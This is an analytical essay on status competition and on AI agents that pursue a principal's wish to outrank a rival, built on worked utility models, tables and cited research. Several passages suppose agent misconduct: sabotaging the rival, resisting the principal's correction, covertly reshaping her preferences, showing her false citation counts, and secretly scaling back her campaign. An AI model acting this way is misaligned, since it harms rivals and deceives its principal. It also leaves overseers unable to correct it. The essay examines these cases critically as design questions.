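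But warmth wouldn't quite give Ana what she wants, because her colleagues could be very fond of her and still never cite her. Nozick was pessimistic about giving everyone the kind of esteem that comes from achievement. He thought people judge themselves by the important ways in which they differ from others, so nobody is proud of having an opposable thumb. Trotsky speculated that under communism everyone would reach the level of Aristotle or Goethe. Nozick thought that reaching that level would then give people no more self-esteem than being able to speak does now. He even suggested there might be a principle of "the conservation of envy". He allowed for some exceptions. He thought a person could sensibly want to be wise or enlightened, but that it would be bizarre to want especially to be more enlightened than somebody else.

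In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) accepted that if people's respect for each other depends on relative wealth, "each man's gain is another's loss". He proposed that a just society should base self-respect on equal citizenship, meaning the same basic rights and liberties for everyone. People would also belong to many associations, which he called "noncomparing groups", and would pay little attention to how much richer the members of other groups were.

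Nozick's point about thumbs applies to equal citizenship too, and he noted that people no longer gain self-esteem from having the vote. But Rawls also argued that having fewer rights than others would be humiliating, because it would publicly mark a person as inferior. Equal citizenship can therefore protect everyone from one kind of contempt, even if nobody takes pride in rights that everyone has. A society can satisfy everyone's wish not to be looked down on in this way, although it cannot satisfy everyone's wish to be looked up to more than others.

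### Admirers made to order

If people cannot all have enough human admirers, AI developers could build artificial ones. One proposal is to create AI companions that take the lowest places in society, so that no human has to. It relies on the claim that people get their sense of worth mainly from those around them, not from a worldwide ranking. It also relies on people being flexible about who counts as a person, since they have often treated animals and even objects as people. If the companions had no moral standing, perhaps because they were not conscious, nobody would suffer from being at the bottom.

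By the count used for the five researchers, this would work, because adding five companions below them would raise each researcher's score by 5 and the humans' total from 10 to 35. But Ana would still be the same number of places behind Ben. The extra points would matter to her only if she compared herself with the companions, and people don't feel important because they outrank an appliance.

The companions' praise might not count either. Psychologists' definition of status includes voluntary deference, and an AI's deference isn't voluntary if its developers designed it to admire its owner whatever the owner does. Ana can't learn anything about her work from its praise, because it would have praised any work. The developers could let the AI judge for itself, but then it might admire Ben more. An AI that could form its own opinions and mind its low position might also have moral standing,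 and then someone whose interests matter would still have low status.

Some people may want only the feeling of being admired, and for them artificial admirers could be enough. One commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay *We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly anything the human mind can) observes that people already get such feelings without defeating anyone, by watching their team win or by playing video games against computer opponents. Another expects secure, affectionate relationships with AIs to make status matter less, because people fixated on status are usually insecure. A third doubts this, predicting that many people will always find a way to feel insecure. None of the commenters offers a way for everyone to have high status at once, but artificial companions might reduce the number of people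 who want it.

### Does abundance end the contest?

Making goods cheaper for everyone does not change anyone's rank, but it could change how much people spend trying to improve it. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI will push the cost of any task with measurable results towards the cost of the computing power it uses. Work that a person has checked and will answer for, such as a medical diagnosis, would stay expensive. So would anything whose value depends on status, scarcity or human origin, a part of the economy they call the "Status Games Economy".

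In this economy, proof that a human was involved becomes a Veblen good, one that people want partly because it is expensive. People would pay extra for another person's undivided attention, and for hand-knitted scarves and live theatre because machines could make cheaper substitutes. Catalini and colleagues compare this to the nineteenth century, when photography made accurate pictures cheap. Painters turned to Impressionism and later to abstraction, where the artist's way of seeing the subject was what mattered.

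The comparison supports the claim that value will move to things machines cannot copy, but those things are not always positional. Someone can love an Impressionist painting without caring who else owns one. Attention is scarce because people have only so many hours, yet two friends who spend an evening together each get the other's attention. This economy is closest to zero-sum where it depends on deliberate scarcity, as with limited editions and digital certificates of ownership.

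Abundance could enlarge contests for status even if nobody came to care more about rank. Suppose someone spends $80 of every $100 on things they want for their own sake and $20 on keeping ahead of others. If AI lowers the cost of the things they want for their own sake from $80 to $8, and they don't want more of them, they have $92 left for competing, unless they decide to work less. Rawls described a similar danger for a whole society. If everyone wants a larger share than others, which they cannot all have, they may become increasingly preoccupied with producing wealth. He thought a just society would avoid this because its members would care little about their relative position.

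In his essay, Barnett responds to people who expect that humans will mainly play status games with each other once AI has ended material scarcity. His first objection is that AIs will take part in social life as friends, romantic partners and competitors, so humans will not be competing only among themselves. He argues that someone who discovered that their closest friend had always been a robot would probably still care about that friend. His second objection is that people will eventually upgrade their own minds, perhaps after moving them onto computers, and become so different from today's humans that it would be strange if they were still preoccupied with the same games.

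Neither objection shows that rank could stop being zero-sum. If AIs were ranked with humans, they would probably take the top places, and the humans would all move down. Several commenters expect this, or think that humans would exclude AIs from their contests, as sports bodies exclude athletes who take drugs, which would leave the human ranking as it was. In the second objection, Barnett predicts that people's preferences will change. If they do, fewer people may care about rank, but people could also upgrade their minds to get ahead of others, as Ana might if Ben did so first.

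Another commenter on the essay argues that even if 99% of people found better things to do, competition for status could still use up a large part of society's wealth. People can use only so much food or housing for its own sake, and extra intelligence may eventually bring less and less benefit, but someone who wants to be ahead of everyone else can always use more resources because rivals can respond. The commenter sees something similar in housing and education today, where greater wealth often leads people to bid against each other for a limited supply. This seems right, but it shows only that there is no upper limit to what people could spend on status. How much they actually spend depends on how many still care about it, which nobody can now estimate with much confidence.

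### What can grow and what cannot

Status is zero-sum when it means a place in a single ranking that everyone involved recognises. If Ana and Ben each want to be better known than the other, an AI could not satisfy both, even with more wealth, more status hierarchies or artificial admirers. At most, these could make one of them care less about being better known.

If Ana wants rank for what it brings, whether her gain is Ben's loss depends on the supply of those things. They cannot both have the one vacant chair. If the university created a second, both could have what they wanted, although one of them would still be better known. Their colleagues can also come to esteem both of them more, as long as they do not judge each only by comparison with the other.

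Everyone's sense of their own standing can also rise at once, but mainly when people value different things. Cleo could be happy as the best singer among the three friends. Ana and Ben are less likely to benefit in this way because they both care so much about the same ranking, and an agent that serves one of them well will usually have to lower the other's place in it.

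## Does an agent that raises its principal's standing harm other people?

Suppose that only Ana has an AI agent, and that Ben is the one colleague she compares herself with. Her utility can then be written with Ben in place of the average:

u = w_A + p(w_A − w_B)

As before, w is well-being apart from any comparison. If p is 1, raising Ana's well-being by one point adds 2 to her utility, one for the point and one for her larger lead over Ben. Lowering Ben's well-being by two points also adds 2. A loyal agent has no reason to prefer one to the other, so it will do whichever is easier.

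For other values of p, a point gained by Ana is worth 1 + p to her and a point lost by Ben is worth p. The agent therefore works against Ben whenever taking a point from him requires less than p/(1 + p) of the effort needed to give Ana one. That fraction is a half at p = 1, a third at p = 0.5 and an eleventh at p = 0.1. It is always below 1, so the agent helps Ana instead when both options take equal effort. But whenever p is above zero, the agent would work against Ben if doing so took little enough effort. Ana would even give up some of her own well-being to lower Ben's, up to almost half a point for each point he loses at p = 1.

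This depends on her having a particular rival. If she compared herself with the average of a thousand researchers, a point lost by any one of them would be worth only p/1000 to her, so sabotage would almost never be worth the trouble.

The economists David Friedman and Robert Frank once argued about whether a concern for position has this ugly side. Friedman recounts in *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* that he had suggested that, on Frank's theory, the rich ought to favour "grinding down the poor". Frank thought this a dark view of human nature. In *Robert Frank's Reply*, which Friedman posted, Frank answers that middle-income people don't spend long hours in poor neighbourhoods to boost their self-esteem, that people mostly compare themselves with others like them, and that nearly everyone dislikes seeing others in distress.

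In the formula, a rival's loss always raises a person's utility, as Friedman says, but Frank is right that people have other motives, which the formula leaves out. Suppose Ana is also fond of Ben and values each point of his well-being at s. His well-being then has a total weight of s − p in her utility, so if s is larger than p, she would rather he did well. An agent that noticed the rivalry but missed the fondness would treat Ben worse than she wants.

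### Three ways of getting ahead

Ana's agent can improve her research, publicise it more, or lower Ben's standing. In the table, p is 1 for both of them, and Ana's standing depends on how far ahead of Ben their colleagues think she is. The publicity takes time and money, which reduces her well-being by one point, and makes her look three points further ahead.

| | Ana's w | Ben's w | Ana's apparent lead | Ana's u | Ben's u | Total u |
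|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Ana improves by 1 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Ana buys publicity | 9 | 6 | 7 | 16 | −1 | 15 |
| Ben loses 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 16 | −2 | 14 |

Ana ends up with 16 points in all three cases. Ben loses one point when she improves, three when she buys publicity and four when her agent works against him. The total rises only when she improves.

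Real actions can affect more than rank. Ben may lose rank to Ana and still be better off overall, because he can build on her better research. Some publicity tells colleagues about work they would want to read. Reporting a serious error in Ben's paper lowers his standing but helps everyone who relies on the paper. Friedman similarly argues that rich patients help pay the fixed cost of developing new drugs, which makes the drugs cheaper for everyone else.

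### Losing fairly

When Ben does end up worse off, he may still have no grounds for complaint. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but that not every harm justifies restriction. He noted that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment, but "society admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared these losses. He thought society should step in only when people succeed through fraud, treachery or force.

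Mill allowed people to compete at others' expense because he thought people in general do better when everyone can pursue their aims without worrying about disappointing rivals, not because he thought the losers' pain was unimportant. This reasoning supports an examination that puts able people into important jobs more strongly than a contest that merely moves admiration from one researcher to another. Mill also required "a legitimate object", but did not explain whether being ahead of somebody could be one. He remarked that many such conflicts come from bad institutions, although some would exist under any institutions.

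The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defines "harm" using a similar distinction. In the sense that matters for Mill's principle, one person harms another by setting back their interests in a way that also wrongs them. If Ana gets the chair by doing better work, she sets back Ben's interests without wronging him, so she does not harm him in this sense. If her agent gets it for her by inventing a charge of misconduct, Ben suffers the same loss but is now harmed, because he has a right that others not lie about him. This definition is useful for sorting clear cases but doesn't settle unclear ones, because someone still has to decide what rights competitors have against each other.

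### Pollution or a higher price?

Frank thinks many losses of position are serious enough to pass Mill's test. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) uses the example of clothes for job interviews. If some candidates buy expensive suits, the others look worse by comparison and have to spend more too. Everyone then has the same chance as before and less money. His larger example is housing. In the United States, school quality depends heavily on local house prices, so when families elsewhere on the income scale buy bigger houses, a middle-income family must spend more or send its children to a below-average school, even if it has never envied its neighbours.

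Frank and two colleagues compared 181 American school districts. They measured inequality by dividing the earnings of a family at the 95th percentile by those of the median family. The median house price was more than $38,000 higher for each additional point in this ratio, after they adjusted for median income, school spending and the share of retired people. That is a large difference, since the median price averaged just under $125,000 across the districts. But a comparison of districts in a single year can't show that spending by top earners raised prices. Attractive places may both attract rich families and have expensive houses.

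Frank's argument depends on tangible harms like these. If the only harm were discomfort, he thinks it might be best to let people bear it, partly because they might get used to it and partly because acting on it could invite complaints. His argument therefore applies to Ben if he loses a job or has to give up his weekends to keep pace with Ana, but hardly at all if she only hurts his pride.

Frank also doesn't think that harm is always a reason to intervene. He borrows an example from the economist Ronald Coase, in which a factory's noise harms a doctor next door. Banning the noise would harm the factory's owner, so it makes sense to ask which of them can adjust more cheaply. Stopping Ana's agent would likewise do Ana some harm. This is one reason Frank prefers taxes on spending to prohibitions.

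Other economists object that losses of position are more like price changes than pollution. If Ana bids against Ben for a flat and pushes the price up by $10,000, Ben either pays more or goes without, but the seller gains the $10,000. *A Tale of Two Externalities* explains that economists tend to leave such effects out of welfare analysis because they are transfers. Rank looks similar, since Ana gains the position that Ben loses. Conversable Economist's *Robert Frank on Context Externalities and Positional Goods* (2012) gives a related reason for being "queasy" about treating social pressures as market failures that a tax could correct.

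Status differs from prices in who receives the transfer. The seller gets the extra $10,000, so Ana has no reason to try to drive the price up. When she overtakes Ben, she gets the benefit of his loss herself, so she will spend time and money to obtain it. Suppose her agent suggests that she work more weekends. She loses 1.5 points of leisure, which she and Ben don't compare, and gains one point of reputation, which they do. At p = 1 the reputation is worth 2 to her, so she comes out half a point ahead. Ben loses a full point, so together they are half a point worse off. Her gain in relative position cancels his loss, which leaves one point of reputation against 1.5 points of lost leisure.

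If Ana compared her leisure with Ben's as keenly as she compares her reputation with his, she would lose 3 by giving up her weekends, so she would stay at home. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) gives the general rule that waste arises because people care more about position in some things than in others. Since people compare houses more than vacations, he expects them to spend too much on houses and take too little time off, much as rival countries buy too many weapons.

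Friedman thinks that markets often deal with this on their own. A developer who builds large and small houses together can charge more for the large ones, whose buyers get to feel superior, but has to discount the small ones to compensate buyers for ranking below their neighbours. Employers can do the same with wages. Friedman admits that this works imperfectly, because people make many comparisons outside the groups they choose to join. Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, also accept that positional scarcity is real but argue that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action.

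These replies are more convincing for a housing development than for a research field. A department might pay Ben a little extra to accept a lower standing than Ana's, but if he works at another university, nobody will charge her for overtaking him. Limiting the contest also may not benefit everyone. *Cardinal Sins?* models the rich as harming those beneath them but not being harmed by them, and in that model the arrangement that is best overall can leave the rich worse off. A restriction might therefore help Ben more than it hurts Ana.

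### What one person's education does to another's

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift describe how people can be made worse off by losing position, even if they feel no envy and spend nothing extra. A girl whose classmates all get private tutors knows as much as she did before, but her education is now worth less in the competition for jobs. In the abstract that Brighouse posted in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), he and Swift argue that "levelling down" a positional good, by taking some of it from those who have most, can therefore make other people better off in absolute terms. *Priority and Position* points out that even someone who cares only about how well off people are, and not about equality itself, would then have a reason to equalise shares.

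Education also has value that does not depend on how much education other people have. Friedman stresses that if all schools improve, students learn more and become better doctors, farmers and parents. If schooling mattered only by comparison, a country could halve every school's budget and lose nothing. Brighouse and Swift accept that some goods have both kinds of value, and that someone who loses out in an unequal or unfair competition may still be better off overall, as the girl might be if she got a worse job but had a much better surgeon.

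Tyssedal rejects the levelling-down claim even for the competitive part of education's value. In his example, ten people compete for three attractive jobs. If the gaps between their qualifications narrow but their ranking doesn't change, the same three people get the jobs. If all ten become equally qualified, employers will have to choose in some other way, which may not favour those who lost before.

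An agent can damage a rival's prospects without changing anyone's rank. Suppose Ana is already ahead of Ben for a post, and her agent improves her CV further. This would do Ben no more harm if hiring committees ranked people perfectly, but real committees make mistakes, so a close second has a better chance than a distant one. To use made-up numbers, Ben might get the post 40% of the time against a slightly stronger Ana and 10% of the time against a much stronger one. Widening the gap would then lower his chances by 30 percentage points.

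### Setting colleagues against each other

The philosopher Waheed Hussain argues in *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020) that competition can be objectionable even when it lowers nobody's chance of success. In his main example, two junior physicists each have a 50% chance of tenure, and each will get it if she makes a significant contribution to the field. The department then merges the two posts into one, which will go to whoever makes the more important contribution. Each still has a 50% chance, but they can no longer wholeheartedly want each other to succeed. Every paper one of them publishes now makes the other more likely to fail, and a candidate who holds back for her colleague's sake is less likely to get tenure.

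Hussain argues that the fault in the competitive scheme is that its rules give each of the two physicists a powerful reason to disregard the other's hopes, in an institution that controls something important and that they can't simply leave. A casual game of tennis gives its players a similar reason, but they can walk away from it and little depends on who wins. He rules out unfairness as the explanation because the department judges both physicists by the same relevant standards. He also rules out inequality of outcome, because he constructs a second pair of schemes that are equally likely to treat the candidates alike and still finds the competitive one worse. In his view, the fault would remain even if the physicists were such good friends that they stayed on good terms throughout.

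He accepts that competition is often useful and that no plausible theory would forbid it altogether. His example is also an easy case, because he stipulates that the department could afford to give both candidates tenure. He points out that when there is only one of something, such as a kidney that two patients need, a lottery would avoid a contest. A university could fill a chair by lottery too, but it would lose the chance to choose the better scholar.

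Hussain criticizes institutions, so on his account Ben should complain to the university before he complains about Ana. Hussain also distinguishes contests that require someone to aim at an opponent's loss from contests that don't. A tennis player can win just by trying to return every ball, with the opponent's defeat only a foreseeable side effect, whereas the winner of a duel has to intend to kill. If Ana wants the chair, her agent is like the tennis player. If she wants to outrank Ben for its own sake, his coming second is part of the agent's goal, even if the contest's rules don't require anyone to aim at that.

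### When the competitor is an AI agent

The agent also has fewer limits than Ana. She might pitch talks to ten conference organisers in a month, while her agent could write to a thousand. The organisers have limited time, so each message makes them less likely to read anybody else's. This is closer to pollution than to a price change, because nobody gains the hours the organisers lose. The agent's speed matters too. Frank thought that people might in time get used to the discomfort of falling behind, but Ben may find that hard if Ana's agent answers his every move within a minute.

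Most people would be embarrassed to nominate themselves for every prize in their field, and their colleagues would think less of them for it. An agent may not be embarrassed, and if it works through private messages, few colleagues will notice the pattern. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, players destroyed each other's money when nobody could tell who had done it, and an agent could give its principal similar anonymity.

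Ana may also never find out how her success affects Ben. Hussain imagines a version of his department in which the two physicists never meet, but one can hear the other's whoops and sobbing through the ventilation. If an agent competed for Ana, she wouldn't have to hear the sobbing. The agent would not hold back for Ben's sake unless its developers had given it some concern for other people or Ana had asked it to. By Hussain's reasoning, sparing Ana discomfort would not remove the fault, because it lies in the reasons the rules create and not in anyone's feelings.

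Some of the differences could help Ben. An agent has no hurt pride of its own that would make it retaliate, and it can keep a full record of what it has done. It could also notice that a second post was about to open and spare Ana and Ben from competing. A strictly loyal agent would do this only if it suited Ana, but it often would suit her.

Mill thought people should be free to advise others to do anything that is permitted, which suggests that if Ana may compete with Ben, others may help her. He left undecided whether this freedom extends to people who make a living by encouraging what society considers an evil, such as keepers of gambling houses. Applying this to AI is an extrapolation, but a company that sells Ana an agent for outranking Ben has some reason to welcome their rivalry, because Ben is then likely to buy one too.

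### Are fair means enough?

Suppose Ana's agent may compete as hard as it likes but must obey Mill's ban on fraud, treachery and force. It can't invent results, leak a draft that Ben shared in confidence or threaten him. This rules out many of the easiest ways to lower Ben's standing, so improving Ana's work will more often be the agent's better option.

The agent can still look for mistakes in Ben's papers. If it finds a serious one and reports it, Ben may lose a great deal, but he has no right to keep the mistake from other researchers, whatever Ana's motive. Suppose the agent also finds 300 trivial slips and posts a separate, accurate comment on each in the week before the committee meets. Ana's papers contain just as many, but the agent has not looked for them. The committee is likely to conclude, wrongly, that Ana is the more careful researcher. This is close enough to fraud that a sensible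 reading of Mill's rule would probably forbid it.

The rule is harder to apply to the thousand pitches to conference organisers, which can all be honest and polite and leave nobody with a false belief. But in the table, publicity left Ben three points worse off and lowered the total, and a ban on fraud, treachery and force does nothing to prevent that.

Mill would ban force, fraud and treachery in competition because he thought permitting them was against the general interest. Honest letters were little cause for concern when each one took somebody an hour to write. But if an agent can send a thousand with almost no effort, Mill's reason could also justify limiting how many it sends.

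## Does it matter whether the agent copies the preference, obeys it or serves the principal's welfare?

So far Ana's agent has pursued her wish to outrank Ben. Its developers could handle that wish in three ways. They could copy it into the agent as a goal of its own, have the agent do whatever Ana wants, or have it do what is good for her, which may differ from what she wants. The choice affects whether Ana ends up with a helper, a rival or a guardian, and how much Ben stands to lose.

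### Copying the wish

A careless developer might copy Ana's utility function with the agent in Ana's place. The agent would then want standing for itself, and Ana would be one of the people it wanted to outrank. It would have a reason to publish a promising result under its own name. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a paper on how robots can learn what people want, warns against this mistake with the example of coffee. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself. A robot that wanted coffee would do little harm, but an agent that wants to be first is in direct conflict with a principal who wants the same.

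The developer could avoid this by keeping Ana's name in the formula, so that the agent wants Ana to be ahead of Ben. This works until she changes her mind. Suppose the agent copied her wish when her p was 1, but her p falls to 0 after she and Ben start a project together. The agent would still give up some of her well-being to lower Ben's, although she no longer gets anything in return. It would also have a reason to stop her from correcting it, because a corrected agent would not keep her ahead.

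### Doing what she wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead describes a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them. The robot doesn't know this function, but its payoff is the human's reward, so it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction. An agent built this way would raise Ana's rank only because it believed she wanted this, and would have no reason to continue once it learned she didn't.

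However, the agent might be slow to learn this. Most alignment methods assume that people's preferences stay the same over time, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out. An agent that makes this assumption will treat any new behaviour as more evidence about an old wish. Suppose it is 99% sure that Ana wants to beat Ben, and that a week in which she ignores his citation count is five times as likely if she doesn't care. After one such week it is still 95% sure that she wants to beat him, and it takes three to conclude that she probably doesn't care. An agent that allowed for her preference to change would reach that conclusion sooner. Ana could also tell it that she no longer cares.

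The agent might also change what Ana wants. If its developers score it on how well it satisfies her preferences, it could score well by steering her to compare herself with someone less successful than Ben. Ana would then be ahead of her new rival, and Ben would be better off. Most people would call this manipulation if the agent did it secretly, but if a friend openly suggested that she stop measuring herself against Ben, they would probably call it good advice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that it is hard to say in general which changes to a person's values are legitimate.

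### Doing what is good for her

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers usually divide theories of well-being, or what is ultimately good for a person, into three families. To compare them, let h be how much good a one-point lead over Ben does Ana. An agent that serves her welfare would then try to increase w_A + h(w_A − w_B), which is the earlier formula with h in place of p, the measure of how much she wants the lead.

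*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's standard definitions. On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is whatever would make their life happiest, so h depends on how much happier Ana is when she believes she is ahead, whether or not she is. An agent that took hedonism literally could show her false citation counts. This would not make Ben worse off, but Ana would resent it if she found out.

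Desire-fulfilment theories hold that the best thing for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. False figures would then do Ana no good, but actually being ahead would be good for her even if she never enjoyed it. In the simplest version, h equals p, so an agent that serves her welfare does the same as one that obeys her. The two can still differ over time, since a desire she holds for two years and regrets for twenty may count for little in her life as a whole.

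Philosophers also disagree about which desires count. In a well-known example of Parfit's, someone meets an ill stranger on a train and comes to want the stranger to be cured. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, notes that many people find it hard to believe that the cure makes the person who wanted it better off, especially if that person never hears of it. If desires about other people's lives don't count, Ana gains nothing when Ben's next book fails, however much she wanted it to. Her wish to outrank him is harder to classify, because it is about both of them.

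On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement. Solving a hard problem would then be good for Ana, but solving it before Ben would add nothing unless the list also included something like honour. If they are friends, h could even be negative, because the rivalry might end the friendship.

The table shows this difference for the three ways of getting ahead from the previous section. It gives the value of each to an agent that obeys Ana when her p is 1, and to agents that serve her welfare when h is 0.1 or 0.

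| | Ana's w | Ana's apparent lead | Obeys her, p = 1 | Serves her welfare, h = 0.1 | Serves her welfare, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Ana improves by 1 | 11 | 5 | 16 | 11.5 | 11 |
| Ana buys publicity | 9 | 7 | 16 | 9.7 | 9 |
| Ben loses 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10.6 | 10 |

The obedient agent has no preference among the three options. Both welfare-serving agents would rather improve her work, and neither would buy the publicity, because it costs her more than the extra lead is worth. But at h = 0.1, the welfare-serving agent would still rather harm Ben than do nothing.

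### Does status make people happier?

For a hedonist, h is a matter of fact, and psychologists and economists have tried to measure something close to it. In *The Local Ladder Effect*, Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011) distinguished a person's income and education from the respect and admiration they get in their face-to-face groups. They ran four studies to test their prediction that respect and admiration matter more for happiness than income and education do.

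One study covered 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities. The researchers measured each student's standing by combining ratings from the rest of the group, the student's own rating and the number of leadership posts held. Students whose standing was one standard deviation higher had well-being about a third of a standard deviation higher, while family income made almost no difference. Another study followed 116 business students from a month before graduation until nine months after it, when most had joined a new workplace. Those who felt more respected there than they had among their classmates became happier, and those who felt less respected became less happy. These students rated both their own standing and happiness, so a good mood could have raised both ratings.

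Anderson and colleagues also surveyed 315 Americans online and asked how powerful and how accepted they felt in their groups. Controlling for acceptance reduced the estimated effect of status from 0.30 to 0.09. This may mean that status makes people happy mainly by making them feel accepted, but the survey can't establish this because it measured everything at once. If it is true, Ana's agent could aim for acceptance directly, and Ben would not have to lose anything.

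Their only experiment asked people to compare themselves with somebody at the top or the bottom of a ladder of respect. Those who compared themselves with the person at the bottom reported higher well-being. The difference disappeared when Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated the comparison. FORRT's *The Local-Ladder Effect*, an entry in a database of replications, gives the replication's effect as −0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 in the original.

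Anderson and Hildreth (2024), in *Status and subjective well-being*, used a different method. They gave 226 students, in groups of five, false feedback about how their teammates had rated everyone's status from 1 to 7. They told each student that their own rating was 4 or 6, and that the others' average was 4 or 6. Students with a 6 reported well-being about 0.41 higher, on a standardised scale, than those with a 4. Students also reported well-being about 0.33 higher when the others had a 4 than when the others had a 6. A fall in everyone else's standing therefore raised reported well-being about four fifths as much as an equal rise in the student's own. If respect replaces w, that would put h at about 4, but the researchers measured how students felt just after reading the ratings.

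Both effects appeared again in a second experiment with 405 students, but each depended on the other. In the control group, well-being among students who had a 4 was 0.46 lower if the others had a 6, while students who had a 6 were hardly affected by how the others had done. Card and colleagues found a similar pattern for pay, where being behind hurt and being ahead helped little. If Ana is already well regarded, pushing Ben down may not make her any happier.

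Half of the 405 students first wrote about their most important values, an exercise that earlier research had found makes people less eager for status. The exercise did not significantly weaken either effect, but it did raise well-being among students who learned that they and all their teammates had a 6. So an agent probably couldn't end Ana's rivalry by reminding her what else she cares about, although the reminder might make her happier in a department where everyone respects each other.

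### How long does the gain last?

An agent that serves Ana's welfare would also need to know whether she would still be happier in five years. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, used yearly surveys of 7,812 West Germans, who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They measured status by a prestige score for each person's occupation. On their estimates, a 50% rise in income adds about 0.09 points to satisfaction in the first year but only 0.03 after four years. A 50% rise in prestige adds about 0.06 points at first and 0.10 after four years.

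The growth in the effect of prestige could easily be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers looked back three years instead of four. They could conclude only that they found no sign of people getting used to higher status. Their data were not ideal for detecting this, because in 81% of cases a person's prestige score did not change from one year to the next. The effects are also small, at most 0.1 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Prestigious jobs are often more interesting and more secure, so some of the gain may come from those qualities rather than from rank.

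The other half of the finding, that people get used to money, is also in doubt. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, found that winners of large Swedish lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller.

Promotions raise pay and rank together, and the gain in job satisfaction does seem to fade. What Works Wellbeing, a British research centre, summarises a study of 2,681 employees in which job satisfaction rose most in the first six months after a promotion, and the gain was no longer statistically significant after two years. The centre also reports that promotion may be followed by poorer mental health in the longer term. Udayar, Urbanaviciute and colleagues (2024) compared 128 promoted employees with 150 similar people who had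 not been promoted, and found mixed effects on job satisfaction and stress over two years. These studies can't isolate the effect of rank, because longer hours and more responsibility could cancel out the pleasure of a higher position.

The unhappiness of losing status may last longer than the pleasure of gaining it. *When is the grass greener on the other side* (2020) used a British survey that followed 10,000 people for 18 years. People who moved to a higher occupational class enjoyed a "honeymoon", while those who moved down were dissatisfied for several years. If Ben lost his position because Ana rose, he might be unhappy long after she had stopped enjoying hers.

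Together, these studies suggest that h is above zero, at least in the short term and for people who would otherwise be near the bottom of a group they know well. They give much less reason to think that moving from second to first in an academic field makes anyone lastingly happier. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people who cared more about power and prominence were less happy, and suggest that longing for status may lower well-being even though having status raises it. An agent that told Ana about Ben's latest successes every morning could make her longing worse.

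### Is it the agent's business?

Suppose the agent concludes from all this that Ana would be happier if she forgot about Ben, and puts less effort into her campaign without telling her. The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. Ana is an adult who knows what she asked for, and she may reasonably care about things other than happiness. She may also be an exception to the averages. Di Tella and colleagues found that left-wing Germans got used to higher income but kept benefiting from higher status, while right-wing Germans got their lasting gain from income. Self-employed people also gained in the long run from income but not from status. An agent that relied only on the average for all 7,812 people would give many of them bad advice.

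One reply is that good friends question such aims too. A friend who thought the rivalry was making Ana miserable would tell her, and she would probably not complain of paternalism. But the friend would say it openly and leave the decision to her. If he had promised to post her job application and left it in a drawer for her own good, she would be right to be angry. The objection is therefore strong against an agent that secretly replaces Ana's aim with a better one, but weak against one that tells her the pleasure of a promotion often fades within two years and asks whether she still wants to go ahead.

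The comparison with friends has limits. A friend usually knows Ana well and has no commercial interest in her choices. An agent's developer may have built the same doubts about ambition into the agents of millions of people, which would give one company's idea of a good life far more influence than any friend's. This is most worrying when welfare is defined by an objective list, because someone has to decide what goes on it.

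*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a compromise in which the agent aims at what a person would want if they were better informed and had thought about it more. If Ana read the studies and still wanted to outrank Ben, the agent would help her. The compromise works well when a wish rests on a mistake, such as Ana's belief that one more prize would make her happy for life. It doesn't help if she would want different things at different times even with all the facts.

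### Taking the standard from the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. It proposes judging an assistant by what a good assistant would do, much as people judge a doctor or lawyer by professional standards and not only by whether the client got what they asked for. In this view, a good assistant respects a person's autonomy and does not manipulate them or try to optimise their life. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It also respects other people's preferences and values, so it might talk someone out of an act of anger or refuse to directly harm others.

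Developers already do something like this. In a common training method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. The paper points out that these people usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally would like to receive it. The model learns a general standard for assistants from their judgements, and still has to learn what each user wants.

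Under this standard, Ana's agent would help with her paper. It might ask her once whether beating Ben is worth giving up her weekends, and would then respect her answer. It would probably refuse to spread a rumour about him. The standard is less clear about the thousand honest letters to conference organisers, which harm Ben only indirectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* does not claim to settle such cases, and argues that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards. Ben has a stake, so he would have some say in what Ana's agent may do. He would not have that say if the agent served only her wishes or her welfare.

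### What Ben can expect

Of the three designs, copying Ana's preference is the worst for Ben. If the agent wants rank for itself, he has one more competitor. If it has a fixed wish for Ana to succeed, it may keep working against him after she has stopped caring. An obedient agent does as much to him as Ana wants and stops when she wants it to. An agent that serves her welfare will usually do the least to him, because being ahead of Ben probably does her less good than she hopes.

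There are exceptions. Suppose Ana sincerely says she doesn't care about rank, so her p is 0, but feels wretched whenever Ben is ahead, so her h is 0.5. An obedient agent would leave Ben alone, but a hedonist agent that served her welfare would work against him whenever taking a point from him required less than a third of the effort of giving her one.

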